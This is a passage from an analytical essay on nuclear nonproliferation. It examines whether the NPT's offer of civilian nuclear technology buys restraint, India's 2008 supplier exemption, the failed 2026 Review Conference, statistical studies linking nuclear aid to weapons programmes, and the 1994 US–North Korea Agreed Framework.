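Most of these projects give a recipient little that it could use in a weapons programme. A radiotherapy machine, for example, treats patients without helping the country build a bomb. Training in reactor operation overlaps more with weapons work, and researchers disagree about whether such help has advanced weapons programmes.

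Another weakness of the programme as a reward for joining the treaty is that governments can benefit from it without joining. The IAEA is older than the treaty and has its own membership. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the agency but never joined the treaty, and they too can take part in technical cooperation and get help with cancer treatment, for example, without renouncing nuclear weapons.

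### Does the benefit buy restraint?

Supporters of the treaty can cite an impressive record. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only one member left in fifty years and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. Knox and Squassoni write that most observers give the treaty the pivotal role in this record.

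The treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments chose whether to join. The CSIS analysis of the statistical evidence describes two hypothetical kinds of member. One never wanted the bomb, so it joins gladly, takes the civilian technology and behaves as it would have anyway. The other was planning a weapon but joins reluctantly because of pressure from allies, fear of isolation and the offer of technology, and inspections and the threat of punishment then hold it back. The treaty restrains only the second, but both look the same in the data because a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide it. A provider faces the same problem with Benson's "normal" aspirant.

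Early statistical studies disagreed on whether treaty members were less likely to proliferate. Of the 13 studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted, six found that they were, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Their own study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tried to account for self-selection. Its unit is the country-year, such as Brazil in 1985. They first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. They then matched country-years with similar likelihoods but different membership, and compared the two groups. The estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

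This is the strongest statistical evidence in the treaty's favour, and the gap is large. However, matching can only account for factors that researchers can observe, and the dataset does not measure a leader's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. CSIS accepts their work as a real advance but doubts that statistics can ever fully isolate the treaty's effect, because countries did not join at random.

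Membership in the treaty brings access to technology under Article IV, but it also brings inspections, legal obligations, disapproval from other states if a government cheats, and some assurance about what neighbours are doing. A comparison of members with non-members measures the combined effect of all of these. Even if the treaty caused the whole difference between the two groups, Article IV's offer of technology might account for very little of it.

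Other explanations put more weight on punishment. In his book on American nonproliferation policy, Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions deterred many governments from starting weapons programmes. Reviewers in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, broadly praised the argument and noted that successful threats are hard to see, because leaders who anticipate sanctions never begin. Miller's argument therefore predicts the same pattern that defenders of the treaty see, many states and few weapons programmes, but gives civilian technology little role.

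Alliances may also explain why some states did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, which gave them much of the security that a bomb would have provided. South Korea had the same protection but worried in the early 1970s that it would not last, and began a secret weapons effort. It ratified the treaty in 1975 under American and Canadian pressure, when it wanted a Canadian reactor. The offer of civilian technology helped in South Korea, but mainly because the suppliers could threaten to withhold it and Washington could make much more serious threats.

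In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) argue that the treaty resulted from cooperation between the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union both gained from stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. Each could restrain its own allies, but it would lose by doing so if the other armed its allies, so each needed the other to show the same restraint. On this account, civilian technology makes the regime easier to run because it makes the arrangement acceptable to states with little interest in weapons, while the superpowers use pressure to deal with the harder cases, the states that want weapons more.

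The collusion argument explains why two rival superpowers wrote the treaty together in the middle of the Cold War, which is hard to explain if the treaty is mainly a deal between rich and poor countries. It does less to explain why the great majority of members still defend the treaty when the superpowers quarrel. Those states gain from one another's restraint. A country may be content without the bomb as long as its neighbours have none, and inspections let it check that they don't.

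Evidence also suggests that the treaty is most useful before a state starts a weapons programme. Jones and co-authors modelled the stages through which states start, continue and abandon such programmes, and found that the nonproliferation regime discourages states without a programme from starting one. Latent capability made states more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, but also more likely to give up a programme, because restarting later would be easier.

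### India's exemption in 2008

A benefit rewards restraint only if a state loses it by refusing. Suppose civilian trade is worth 5 to a member, but an outsider can still get trade worth 4. Joining then brings a gain of only 1, which would not be enough in the earlier example, where building was worth 4.

For years the supplier states tried to keep this gap wide. After India's test they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. In 1992 the group decided to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In 1995 the treaty's members endorsed the same condition for new supply contracts and added a second, that the buyer make a legally binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India met neither condition, and its reactors ran short of uranium.

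In July 2005, however, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced they would work towards full civilian nuclear cooperation. The United States wanted a closer partnership with India, partly because of China's rise. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, agreed to exempt India from its rule. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, had resisted.

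In return, India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones and agreed to place 14 of the 22 power reactors it was operating or building under IAEA safeguards. It also promised to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology. It kept its weapons, could still make more, and left eight reactors outside inspection.

Supporters argued that India had a good record of not helping other countries get the bomb, that it would never join the treaty as a non-nuclear state, and that some inspection was better than none. Critics replied that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. They also feared that other governments would ask for the same treatment. Pakistan did ask, and China went on to supply it with more reactors, which Beijing justified under an agreement made before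 China joined the group.

India's exemption shows that suppliers will not reliably reserve civilian nuclear trade for states that accept restraint. They changed the rule when an outsider became important enough, and members that had given up weapons decades earlier received no compensation for the lost advantage. No member has since left the treaty over the exemption, which suggests that most did not stay for exclusive access to civilian technology. The exemption is still a weak precedent for a state thinking of leaving, because India never broke the treaty and spent more than three decades largely cut off from nuclear trade.

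### Complaints and the 2026 Review Conference

Members meet every five years to review the treaty, and non-nuclear states use these conferences to press their claims to technology transfer and disarmament. Both were already in dispute at the first conference in 1975, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian research institute MP-IDSA. Many developing countries regard the suppliers' export rules as a breach of Article IV, because a group they did not choose decides what they may buy. Suppliers answer that Articles I and III oblige them to be careful, and that a right to use nuclear energy "in conformity with" the treaty cannot entitle a government to buy whatever it wants.

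On disarmament, the nuclear-weapon states can point to large reductions. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, reports that all the nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces and several are expanding them. BASIC argues that demands for restraint are now one-sided, which undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty's legitimacy even though its legal obligations remain.

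The non-nuclear states have little leverage over disarmament. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. They could have extended it for another fixed period and made the next renewal depend on progress with disarmament. Instead they extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states gave up that leverage before disarmament was complete. In return they received political commitments that proved easier to drop.

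The 2026 Review Conference ended in New York on 22 May after four weeks without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. Iran was the immediate obstacle. The final draft contained the line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited by Flatoff and Kimball in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on criticism of Iran, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. The United States then proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked this, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

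The drafts had already lost most of their force on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists deletions between the first and last versions, including criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean that five states could keep their weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball say the five nuclear-weapon states worked together "methodically" to remove specific commitments, even while they accused one another of secret tests and arms build-ups.

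This only partly fits Coe and Vaynman's picture of collusion. The five still cooperated to protect their own arsenals, but they no longer agreed on stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme also disappeared from the last draft, apparently because Russia objected. If restraint depends mostly on pressure from the great powers, their disagreement over Iran and North Korea may endanger the treaty more than the failure to agree on a document.

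Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep their promises while disarmament stalled. So far, nearly all the non-nuclear states have kept theirs. The European Leadership Network observed that a large majority of them were prepared to accept the weakened text, although it dropped much of what they had asked for.

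## Whether civilian nuclear aid leads to weapons programmes

Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty received reactors, fuel or training and never built weapons, whereas India used such help to make a bomb. Political scientists have tried to learn which outcome is more typical by comparing countries that received nuclear aid with countries that did not. Their answers differ, partly because they define aid differently and measure different results.

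A country that receives civilian nuclear aid may gain latent capability, start a weapons programme or finish a bomb. It may also use its latent capability as leverage, by hinting that it will build weapons unless other governments give it something. These outcomes do not always occur together. Japan has enrichment and reprocessing plants but has never started a weapons programme, while Libya started one and never finished a bomb. Aid nearly always adds something to latent capability, so most of the statistical dispute is about whether it also leads to programmes and bombs.

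Several of the studies take their dates for weapons programmes from the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. In their coding, a country starts to pursue weapons when cabinet-level officials decide to build them, when it moves towards making a usable weapon, or when it develops technology that has no other purpose. It finishes a bomb when it first explodes a device or, if it doesn't test, when it first assembles a weapon it could deliver.

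### Agreements on civilian cooperation

The broadest claim comes from Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He studied more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another civilian nuclear help. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. This held even for help that suppliers regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist, and urged the United States and other suppliers to reconsider what they offer.

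The reasoning is that aid lowers the cost of a weapons programme years before the government wants one. A government that already has nuclear engineers expects a programme to be cheaper and more likely to succeed, so it is more tempted to start one when a neighbour becomes dangerous. In the acceptance inequality, C falls first and V rises later. India fits this pattern well because it received aid before its war with China.

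In his book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann also separated the agreements by type and found that countries with nuclear power agreements were more likely to seek weapons. However, an agreement is only a promise of help, and more than twenty countries in his data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. If such a country later sought weapons, a power reactor cannot be the reason, although the country may have received training under the same agreement.

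Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that countries receiving IAEA technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Fuel-cycle projects overlap with weapons work far more than most of the agency's other projects do, so the finding is a reason to look closely at fuel-cycle aid but provides little evidence about other IAEA aid. It also doesn't show whether the projects encouraged governments to seek weapons or whether governments already interested in weapons asked for the projects.

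### Enrichment plants and bomb designs

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied a much narrower kind of help, which he called sensitive assistance. A state provided it by helping another state design or build nuclear weapons, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Reactors, fuel services and scientific exchanges did not count. He found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000.

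This help would matter because the technology is hard to master. A centrifuge plant enriches uranium by spinning metal cylinders at about 300 metres a second, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep them from crashing. Iraq tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and failed with most of them. Chinese technicians helped Pakistan and stayed until its enrichment plant was fully working. Israel had only a small research reactor in 1958. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant and gave it a weapon design, and by 1967 Israel had assembled its first bomb.

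Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. A quarter of the recipients had the bomb by 2000, compared with about 4 per cent of the other countries in Kroenig's sample of 156. Kroenig then used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance that a country without the bomb will get it in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government, he found that sensitive assistance made this chance about eight times as high, an increase of 711 per cent. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent. When he compared recipients only with similar countries that had received no such help, the estimate rose to more than 1,200 per cent.

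These large numbers depend on very few cases. Kroenig reports that the result is no longer statistically significant if he removes any two of China, Israel and Pakistan. He also says Egypt failed to get the bomb because suppliers turned it away, yet his own list includes French help with Egyptian reprocessing in 1980. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, since a working enrichment plant is most of what a bomb-maker needs, but its size is very uncertain.

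The suppliers in the three cases where the recipient built a bomb were not rewarding restraint. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted China to be able to deter one. France supplied a weapon design knowing its purpose. Other deals on the list had a civilian purpose, including French help to Japan with reprocessing and German help to Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing. Neither Japan nor Brazil built a bomb.

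Kroenig also tested whether foreign help with building a reactor had the same effect. Countries that had received it were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and in some versions of the model the difference was statistically significant. He suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain might be working. Another possible explanation is that suppliers preferred to sell reactors to governments they already trusted.

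This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's warning about reactors. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) continued the argument in the journal *International Security* with *Correspondence*, a response to Fuhrmann's article. Part of the disagreement arises because Fuhrmann and Kroenig counted different things. Fuhrmann's agreements include a great deal of training and research that never led to a reactor, and his outcomes include starting a weapons programme as well as finishing a bomb. Kroenig's main test covers only finished bombs, although he reports similar results for sensitive assistance when he used earlier stages instead.

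### Power stations

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) examined whether countries that generate nuclear power are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction. His main data run from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000.

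Judging by the simple historical record, nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons programmes. By 2009, 28 countries had started energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) started an energy programme before a weapons programme, and Iran had suspended construction of its reactor when it began weapons work. Of the five, only Argentina had a power reactor running before its weapons programme began, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

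Miller then estimated nine statistical models, using three measures of an energy programme and different sets of controls. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of the models, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of them. He also found little difference in whether countries that sought a bomb succeeded in building one. Four of the nine that sought weapons alongside an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight that sought them without one. Miller judged that North Korea belonged in the group without an energy programme. Moving it to the other group changes the success rates to 50 per cent with an energy programme and about 29 per cent without, but the numbers are too small for even that gap to be statistically significant.

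Miller accepts that power programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but he argues that they also make it politically harder. Foreign companies and inspectors visit, which gives other governments more chances to notice weapons work. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in about 15 per cent of cases where the country had an energy programme, and in about 52 per cent where it did not. They also overestimated the progress of countries with energy programmes nearly half the time, so the lower figure does not show that they were more accurate about those countries. But exaggerated suspicion does little to help a government avoid pressure. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years if they had an energy programme, and in 9 per cent if they did not.

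Power programmes also give suppliers something they can threaten to withhold. Taiwan began building reactors in the 1970s, soon after starting a weapons programme, and relied on American fuel. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity. Sweden originally designed its energy programme to supply plutonium for weapons as well. But its reactors used American heavy water, and its engineers then decided that light-water reactors running on enriched American fuel made more financial sense. That fuel came with inspections. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but its wish for cheap electricity had made the weapons option considerably more expensive.

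In the acceptance inequality, a reactor programme lowers C and raises S. In the earlier example, building was worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. Suppose reactor training cuts C to 3, but the country comes to depend on imported fuel and the risk of losing it raises S to 4. Building is now worth 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, so the country has less reason to build a bomb even though it is more able to build one.

The result depends on suppliers being willing to cut a country off. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired the bomb while they had energy programmes. France faced no American sanctions. India and Pakistan did, but Washington waived them when it had other priorities. South Africa expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever it did about its weapons, so giving them up offered no relief. The suppliers have also changed. American companies had sold only four of the 60 reactors under construction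 worldwide in 2017, and Russia dominated the export market. Miller thought the United States could use other forms of pressure, such as its control of access to finance, but he did not consider this guaranteed.

A country that is refused a reactor can still pursue a weapon in secret. Israel, North Korea and Syria all built secret facilities without an energy programme. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

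### A large ratio on a small base

Before he added controls, Miller found that a country without an energy programme had a 0.20 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any one year. For a country with an energy programme the chance was 0.51 per cent, about two and a half times as high. To turn a yearly chance into a thirty-year one, take the probability of not starting in a single year, raise it to the power of thirty, and subtract the result from one:

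1 − 0.9980³⁰ ≈ 0.058

1 − 0.9949³⁰ ≈ 0.142

These calculations make the simplifying assumption that the risk is the same every year. Some of the gap arises because countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised. When Miller controlled for this, the odds ratio fell to 1.4. The last row below applies that ratio to the same base.

| Country | Chance of starting in one year | Chance over thirty years |
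|---|---|---|
| No energy programme | 0.20% | 5.8% |
| Energy programme, no controls | 0.51% | 14.2% |
| Energy programme, after controls for wealth and industry | about 0.28% | about 8% |

Energy programmes raise the yearly risk that a country will seek a weapon by 150 per cent, but about 86 in every 100 countries with such a programme would still go thirty years without seeking one. The difference is large enough to matter to a supplier with many customers. Among thirty countries, the first two rows imply about two new weapons programmes in thirty years without reactors and about four with them.

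These estimates are also imprecise. The percentages correspond to about four starts in 780 country-years with an energy programme and eleven in 5,418 without. With only four starts, the true yearly rate could be anything from about 0.14 to 1.3 per cent by a standard calculation, or from below the rate for other countries to more than six times as high. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, but replies that most of his estimates are small and negative, whereas they should be large and positive if the usual view were right. This is a fair reply to the claim that reactors make weapons programmes very likely, but it does not rule out a moderate increase.

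### Who receives the aid

As with treaty membership, countries that receive nuclear aid differ from other countries even before they receive it, because governments' requests for reactors and suppliers' decisions to provide them are not random. This selection problem can bias estimates of the aid's effect in either direction.

Countries that receive civilian nuclear aid could start weapons programmes more often even if aid has no effect, because governments that want the bomb may seek out aid. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 want the bomb, and half of those start a weapons programme whether or not they receive aid. The other 80 never do. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 receive aid, eight of the 40 aided countries start programmes (20 per cent), compared with two of the 60 others (about 3 per cent), a sixfold difference that aid did not cause.

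If suppliers are instead suspicious and give aid to only four of the 20, along with 36 of the 80, two of the 40 aided countries start programmes (5 per cent), compared with eight of the 60 others (13 per cent). The aid now appears to prevent weapons programmes, although it still has no effect on them.

Both kinds of selection seem to occur. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that suppliers use civilian aid for strategic purposes, such as strengthening their allies and the enemies of their enemies. An ally may need a bomb less because the supplier protects it, while a country that shares a dangerous enemy with the supplier may need one more. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* likewise found that strategic motives best explain who gives sensitive assistance. States were more likely to give it to countries that shared an enemy with them, and those countries had their own reasons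 to want the bomb.

Researchers can reduce the problem by controlling for rivalries and alliances, comparing recipients with similar non-recipients, or measuring aid in one year and weapons decisions in the next. Miller also looked for cases in which suppliers had stopped risky countries from building power reactors, since such cases would make reactors look safer than they are. He found that suppliers had tried to stop Libya and Iran, succeeding only with Libya, and that both countries had already begun weapons programmes. But a leader who privately wants a bomb may apply for training and fuel-cycle help long before making a decision that historians could date.

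India's case shows how much depends on definitions. Fuhrmann counts civilian agreements like the one for CIRUS as aid. Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance leaves out reactors, so India is one of his six countries that built the bomb without such assistance. Miller's measure of an energy programme leaves out research reactors, and so excludes CIRUS, which supplied the material for India's bomb. Each definition is defensible for the question its author asked, but using Miller's result to defend a sale like CIRUS would be a misreading.

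The studies provide fairly strong evidence that help with enrichment or reprocessing makes a bomb more likely if the recipient wants one, and the engineering makes this statistical result credible. Power reactors that run on imported fuel under inspection have at most a modest effect, and perhaps none, on whether countries seek weapons. The evidence on training, research reactors and general cooperation is more disputed. Miller suggests that smaller projects may carry more risk than power stations because they attract less scrutiny and the recipient has less to lose if they are withdrawn. This hypothesis would reconcile his findings with those of Fuhrmann and of Brown and Kaplow. If it is right, a large, visible benefit that needs continuing supply from abroad may be safer than a small one that leaves the country with knowledge and nothing that suppliers could withdraw.

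### Latent capability as leverage

All these studies treat a country that never seeks the bomb as a success. Fuhrmann and Tkach found 31 countries with enrichment or reprocessing facilities, 21 of which never acquired weapons. By Miller's count, 15 of those 21 had energy programmes. But these countries may still have gained something from being able to build a bomb.

When a shared facility makes a weapons programme cheaper and raises the value of building weapons from 4 to 6, as in the earlier example, the recipient can demand 6 instead of 4 for the same restraint. It can do so without starting a programme, provided other governments believe that it might start one. This increase would not appear in a study that counted only weapons programmes and bombs.

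In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe examines when a state can win concessions by offering not to build nuclear weapons. The state must convince others both that it will build the bomb if they refuse and that it will stop if they agree. The threat is not believable if the state has very little nuclear technology, but if it has a great deal, others will doubt its promise because it could accept the concessions and resume work within months. Volpe therefore argues that leverage is greatest at a middle level of capability, where both the threat and the promise are believable. This implies that civilian nuclear aid can strengthen a recipient's bargaining position at first, but beyond some point can make a deal harder to reach.

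Latent capability may also deter attack. Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) suggests, for example, that an attacked country might respond by building a bomb, or that the attacker might suspect it already has one. He presents statistical and historical evidence that latent capability can increase a country's influence, but also that it can provoke arms races and military conflict. Governments that have halted a weapons programme often keep the technology for deterrence and influence. This strategy, known as hedging, avoids the sanctions and expense that an arsenal would bring.

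Miller replies that latent capability is still much better than a bomb, since a country without nuclear weapons cannot start a nuclear war, even by accident. He also believes that timely intelligence and the threat of sanctions are a large part of why Germany, Japan, South Korea and Sweden stopped at that stage. In 2017 he included Iran among these countries. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and the war that began in 2026 show that latent capability offers uncertain protection. It can give an opponent a reason to strike before the bomb exists, as Israel did in 1981 when it destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor.

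## The 1994 reactor deal with North Korea

North Korea used its latent capability as leverage, much as Volpe describes. By the early 1990s it had a small reactor that produced plutonium and was building two much larger ones. It offered to give up all three in return for modern power reactors and normal relations with the United States. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The deal lasted eight years, and in October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device.

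The small reactor, at Yongbyon, started running in 1986, a year after North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006) describes its design as ideally suited to making plutonium for weapons. Like CIRUS, it could run on the country's own natural uranium. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Early the next year the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but in June it suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and it proposed the reactor trade that same month. A year later it unloaded the reactor's fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and the United States considered attacking Yongbyon before talks resumed.

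### The order of exchange

The *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994) gave North Korea one month to freeze its graphite reactors and related facilities, and inspectors would monitor the freeze. The United States had to arrange for light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was complete, it also had to arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, starting within three months and rising to 500,000 tons a year. Both governments promised to reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months, to open liaison offices in each other's capitals and, as relations improved, to exchange ambassadors. The United States would also give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

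Heavy fuel oil burns in boilers and is of little use in tanks or aircraft, so it could replace energy without adding much to North Korea's military strength. In an ordinary power station, 500,000 tons would supply roughly 200 megawatts all year. The three frozen reactors had a planned capacity of 255 megawatts, but only 5 megawatts were in operation. The quantity was generous, since most of the oil replaced electricity that North Korea had never generated.

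A December 1995 supply agreement specified the later steps. The table follows the reconstruction by Christopher Lawrence, a scholar of science and international affairs, in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020).

| The United States and its partners | North Korea |
|---|---|
| Give a presidential letter of assurance and start oil shipments | Freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant, and puts its spent fuel under IAEA surveillance |
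| Form a consortium and sign the supply agreement | Allows routine inspections of facilities outside the freeze |
| Build a significant portion of the first reactor, without its key nuclear components | Complies fully with safeguards, including inspection of a suspected waste site |
| Begin delivering the key nuclear components | Begins sending about 8,000 spent fuel rods abroad |
| Complete the first reactor | Begins dismantling its graphite reactors and reprocessing plant |
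| Complete the second reactor | Finishes dismantling them |

The arrangement in the third row settled a long argument. American law prohibited the export of nuclear components to a country in dispute with the IAEA, while North Korea wanted to see real construction before it answered questions about its past. American negotiators asked experts how much of a reactor a builder could finish without those components, and they scheduled the inspections for that point. North Korea would then have an expensive building that it could not use as a power station without letting the inspectors in.

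Neither side trusted the other's written promises, so the negotiators chose steps that would be hard to reverse. The Agreed Framework was not a treaty, and the American delegation's lawyer called it a framework for action rather than an agreement. Clinton (1994), in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the interim energy. But he could not spend money without Congress, and less than three weeks later the Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of both houses.

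### Why light-water reactors

A light-water reactor needs enriched uranium because the ordinary water that slows its neutrons absorbs more of them than graphite does. North Korea could not make this fuel, so suppliers could stop the reactors by withholding it. Operators must shut the reactor down to unload the fuel, and satellites can detect the shutdown. Inspectors can also count the fuel assemblies. In normal operation, the fuel stays in the reactor for years, far longer than a bomb-maker would choose.

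Critics objected that light-water reactors still make plutonium. The two promised reactors would have produced several hundred kilograms a year, probably more than the three graphite reactors combined, and an operator who unloaded the fuel early would get plutonium closer to weapons grade. Supporters could reply that North Korea would have dismantled its reprocessing plant by the time the second reactor was finished, and that early unloading would be obvious and would lead suppliers to cut off the country's fuel. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on suppliers acting quickly and on North Korea not building a second reprocessing plant in secret.

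Senators also asked why North Korea needed nuclear power. Coal-fired stations would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to the country's weak electricity grid. Gary Samore, an American official who worked on the deal, recalled that when pressed, the North Koreans said something like "Kim Il-sung said so".

Lawrence argues that the reactors were attractive because they were expensive and slow to build. North Korea faced a commitment problem, because its plutonium programme was its only bargaining chip. An enemy could have supplied a coal station and then ended its involvement, whereas nuclear reactors would have required years of investment, followed by decades of foreign help with fuel, safety and repairs. Robert Gallucci, who led the American delegation, told Lawrence that the North Koreans wanted the United States "hardwired in".

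This also explains a dispute over the reactors' nationality that lasted more than a year. North Korea wanted American reactors with American financing. The Clinton administration knew that Congress would not pay for them, so it arranged for South Korea and Japan to pay and proposed a South Korean design. North Korea accepted only after the supply agreement described the design as an advanced version of one of American origin. If North Korea had wanted only electricity, it would have had little reason to risk the deal over a label. National pride is another possible explanation, though North Korea did say at the time that the South Korean reactors raised doubts about American intentions.

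### Late oil and unbuilt reactors

The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), in March 1995. The supply agreement followed in December, eight months later than planned.

The oil was the Americans' main responsibility, and they underestimated what it would cost them. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress in 1995 that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year, with other countries paying the rest. Some senators remembered this as a promise never to exceed $30 million. The United States paid $9.5 million in 1995 and $22 million in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). American diplomats asked 37 countries to contribute, with disappointing results.

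*KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), the record of a Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing in July 1998, shows that KEDO was seriously short of money and behind on its oil deliveries. With almost three quarters of the fuel year gone, it had delivered 152,000 of the 500,000 tons due. It needed $60 million to $65 million a year for oil, but the administration had asked Congress for $35 million. The committee chairman put KEDO's debt at $47 million, and the State Department put it at $38 million. North Korea warned of "unpredictably serious" consequences and began maintenance on its reprocessing plant. Rust Deming, the State Department's witness, testified that this work took place under IAEA supervision and did not violate the agreement, and that all the frozen facilities remained frozen. He also said that the United States had delivered the full amount of oil in every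 calendar year, though not always in every fuel year.

Reactor construction was even further behind. KEDO estimated the cost at $4.6 billion. South Korea promised 70 per cent, or about $3.2 billion, and Japan promised $1 billion, which left roughly $400 million without a clear source. At the time of the hearing, KEDO had spent almost a year preparing the site and had not yet started the foundations. It poured the first concrete in August 2002, only a year before the target date for finishing both reactors. North Korea caused some of the delay. In September 1996 one of its submarines, carrying commandos, ran aground on the South Korean coast, and the project stalled for months.

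The political benefits also came late or not at all. Neither government ever opened a liaison office. Clinton announced a broad easing of trade sanctions in September 1999, more than four years after the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*. The same report says that the United States gave North Korea more than 500,000 tons of food that year in exchange for access to a suspected nuclear site at Kumchang-ri, where inspectors found empty tunnels. Washington had to negotiate this separate deal because the Agreed Framework had no procedure for checking such suspicions quickly.

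By the end of 2004, South Korea had contributed $1.36 billion to KEDO, Japan $481 million, the United States $405 million and the European Union $121 million. Nearly all of the American contribution paid for oil.

### The hidden programme and the rupture

Light-water reactors would have made North Korea depend on foreign enriched uranium, but the country was also secretly trying to learn how to enrich uranium itself. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with intelligence about the programme, and said afterwards that North Korean officials had admitted it. North Korea later denied this. In November KEDO's board decided to stop the oil shipments, starting in December. According to KEDO, North Korea then expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003 and restarted Yongbyon. North Korea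 claimed that it had already served all but one day of the required notice period in 1993.

KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and ended the project on 31 May 2006, but it could not recover what it had left behind. According to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, North Korea intended to take over the site and everything on it, while KEDO wanted its equipment back and compensation for its investment. Losing the oil also hurt North Korea less than it might have, because the value of China's fuel shipments to the country nearly doubled over the following two years.

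On 9 October 2006 North Korea carried out its first nuclear test. The plutonium came from its own reactor at Yongbyon, and nothing KEDO supplied had brought the country noticeably closer to the bomb. In this respect the deal was much safer than the sale of CIRUS, although nobody can say how safe the finished reactors would have been.

### What the freeze prevented

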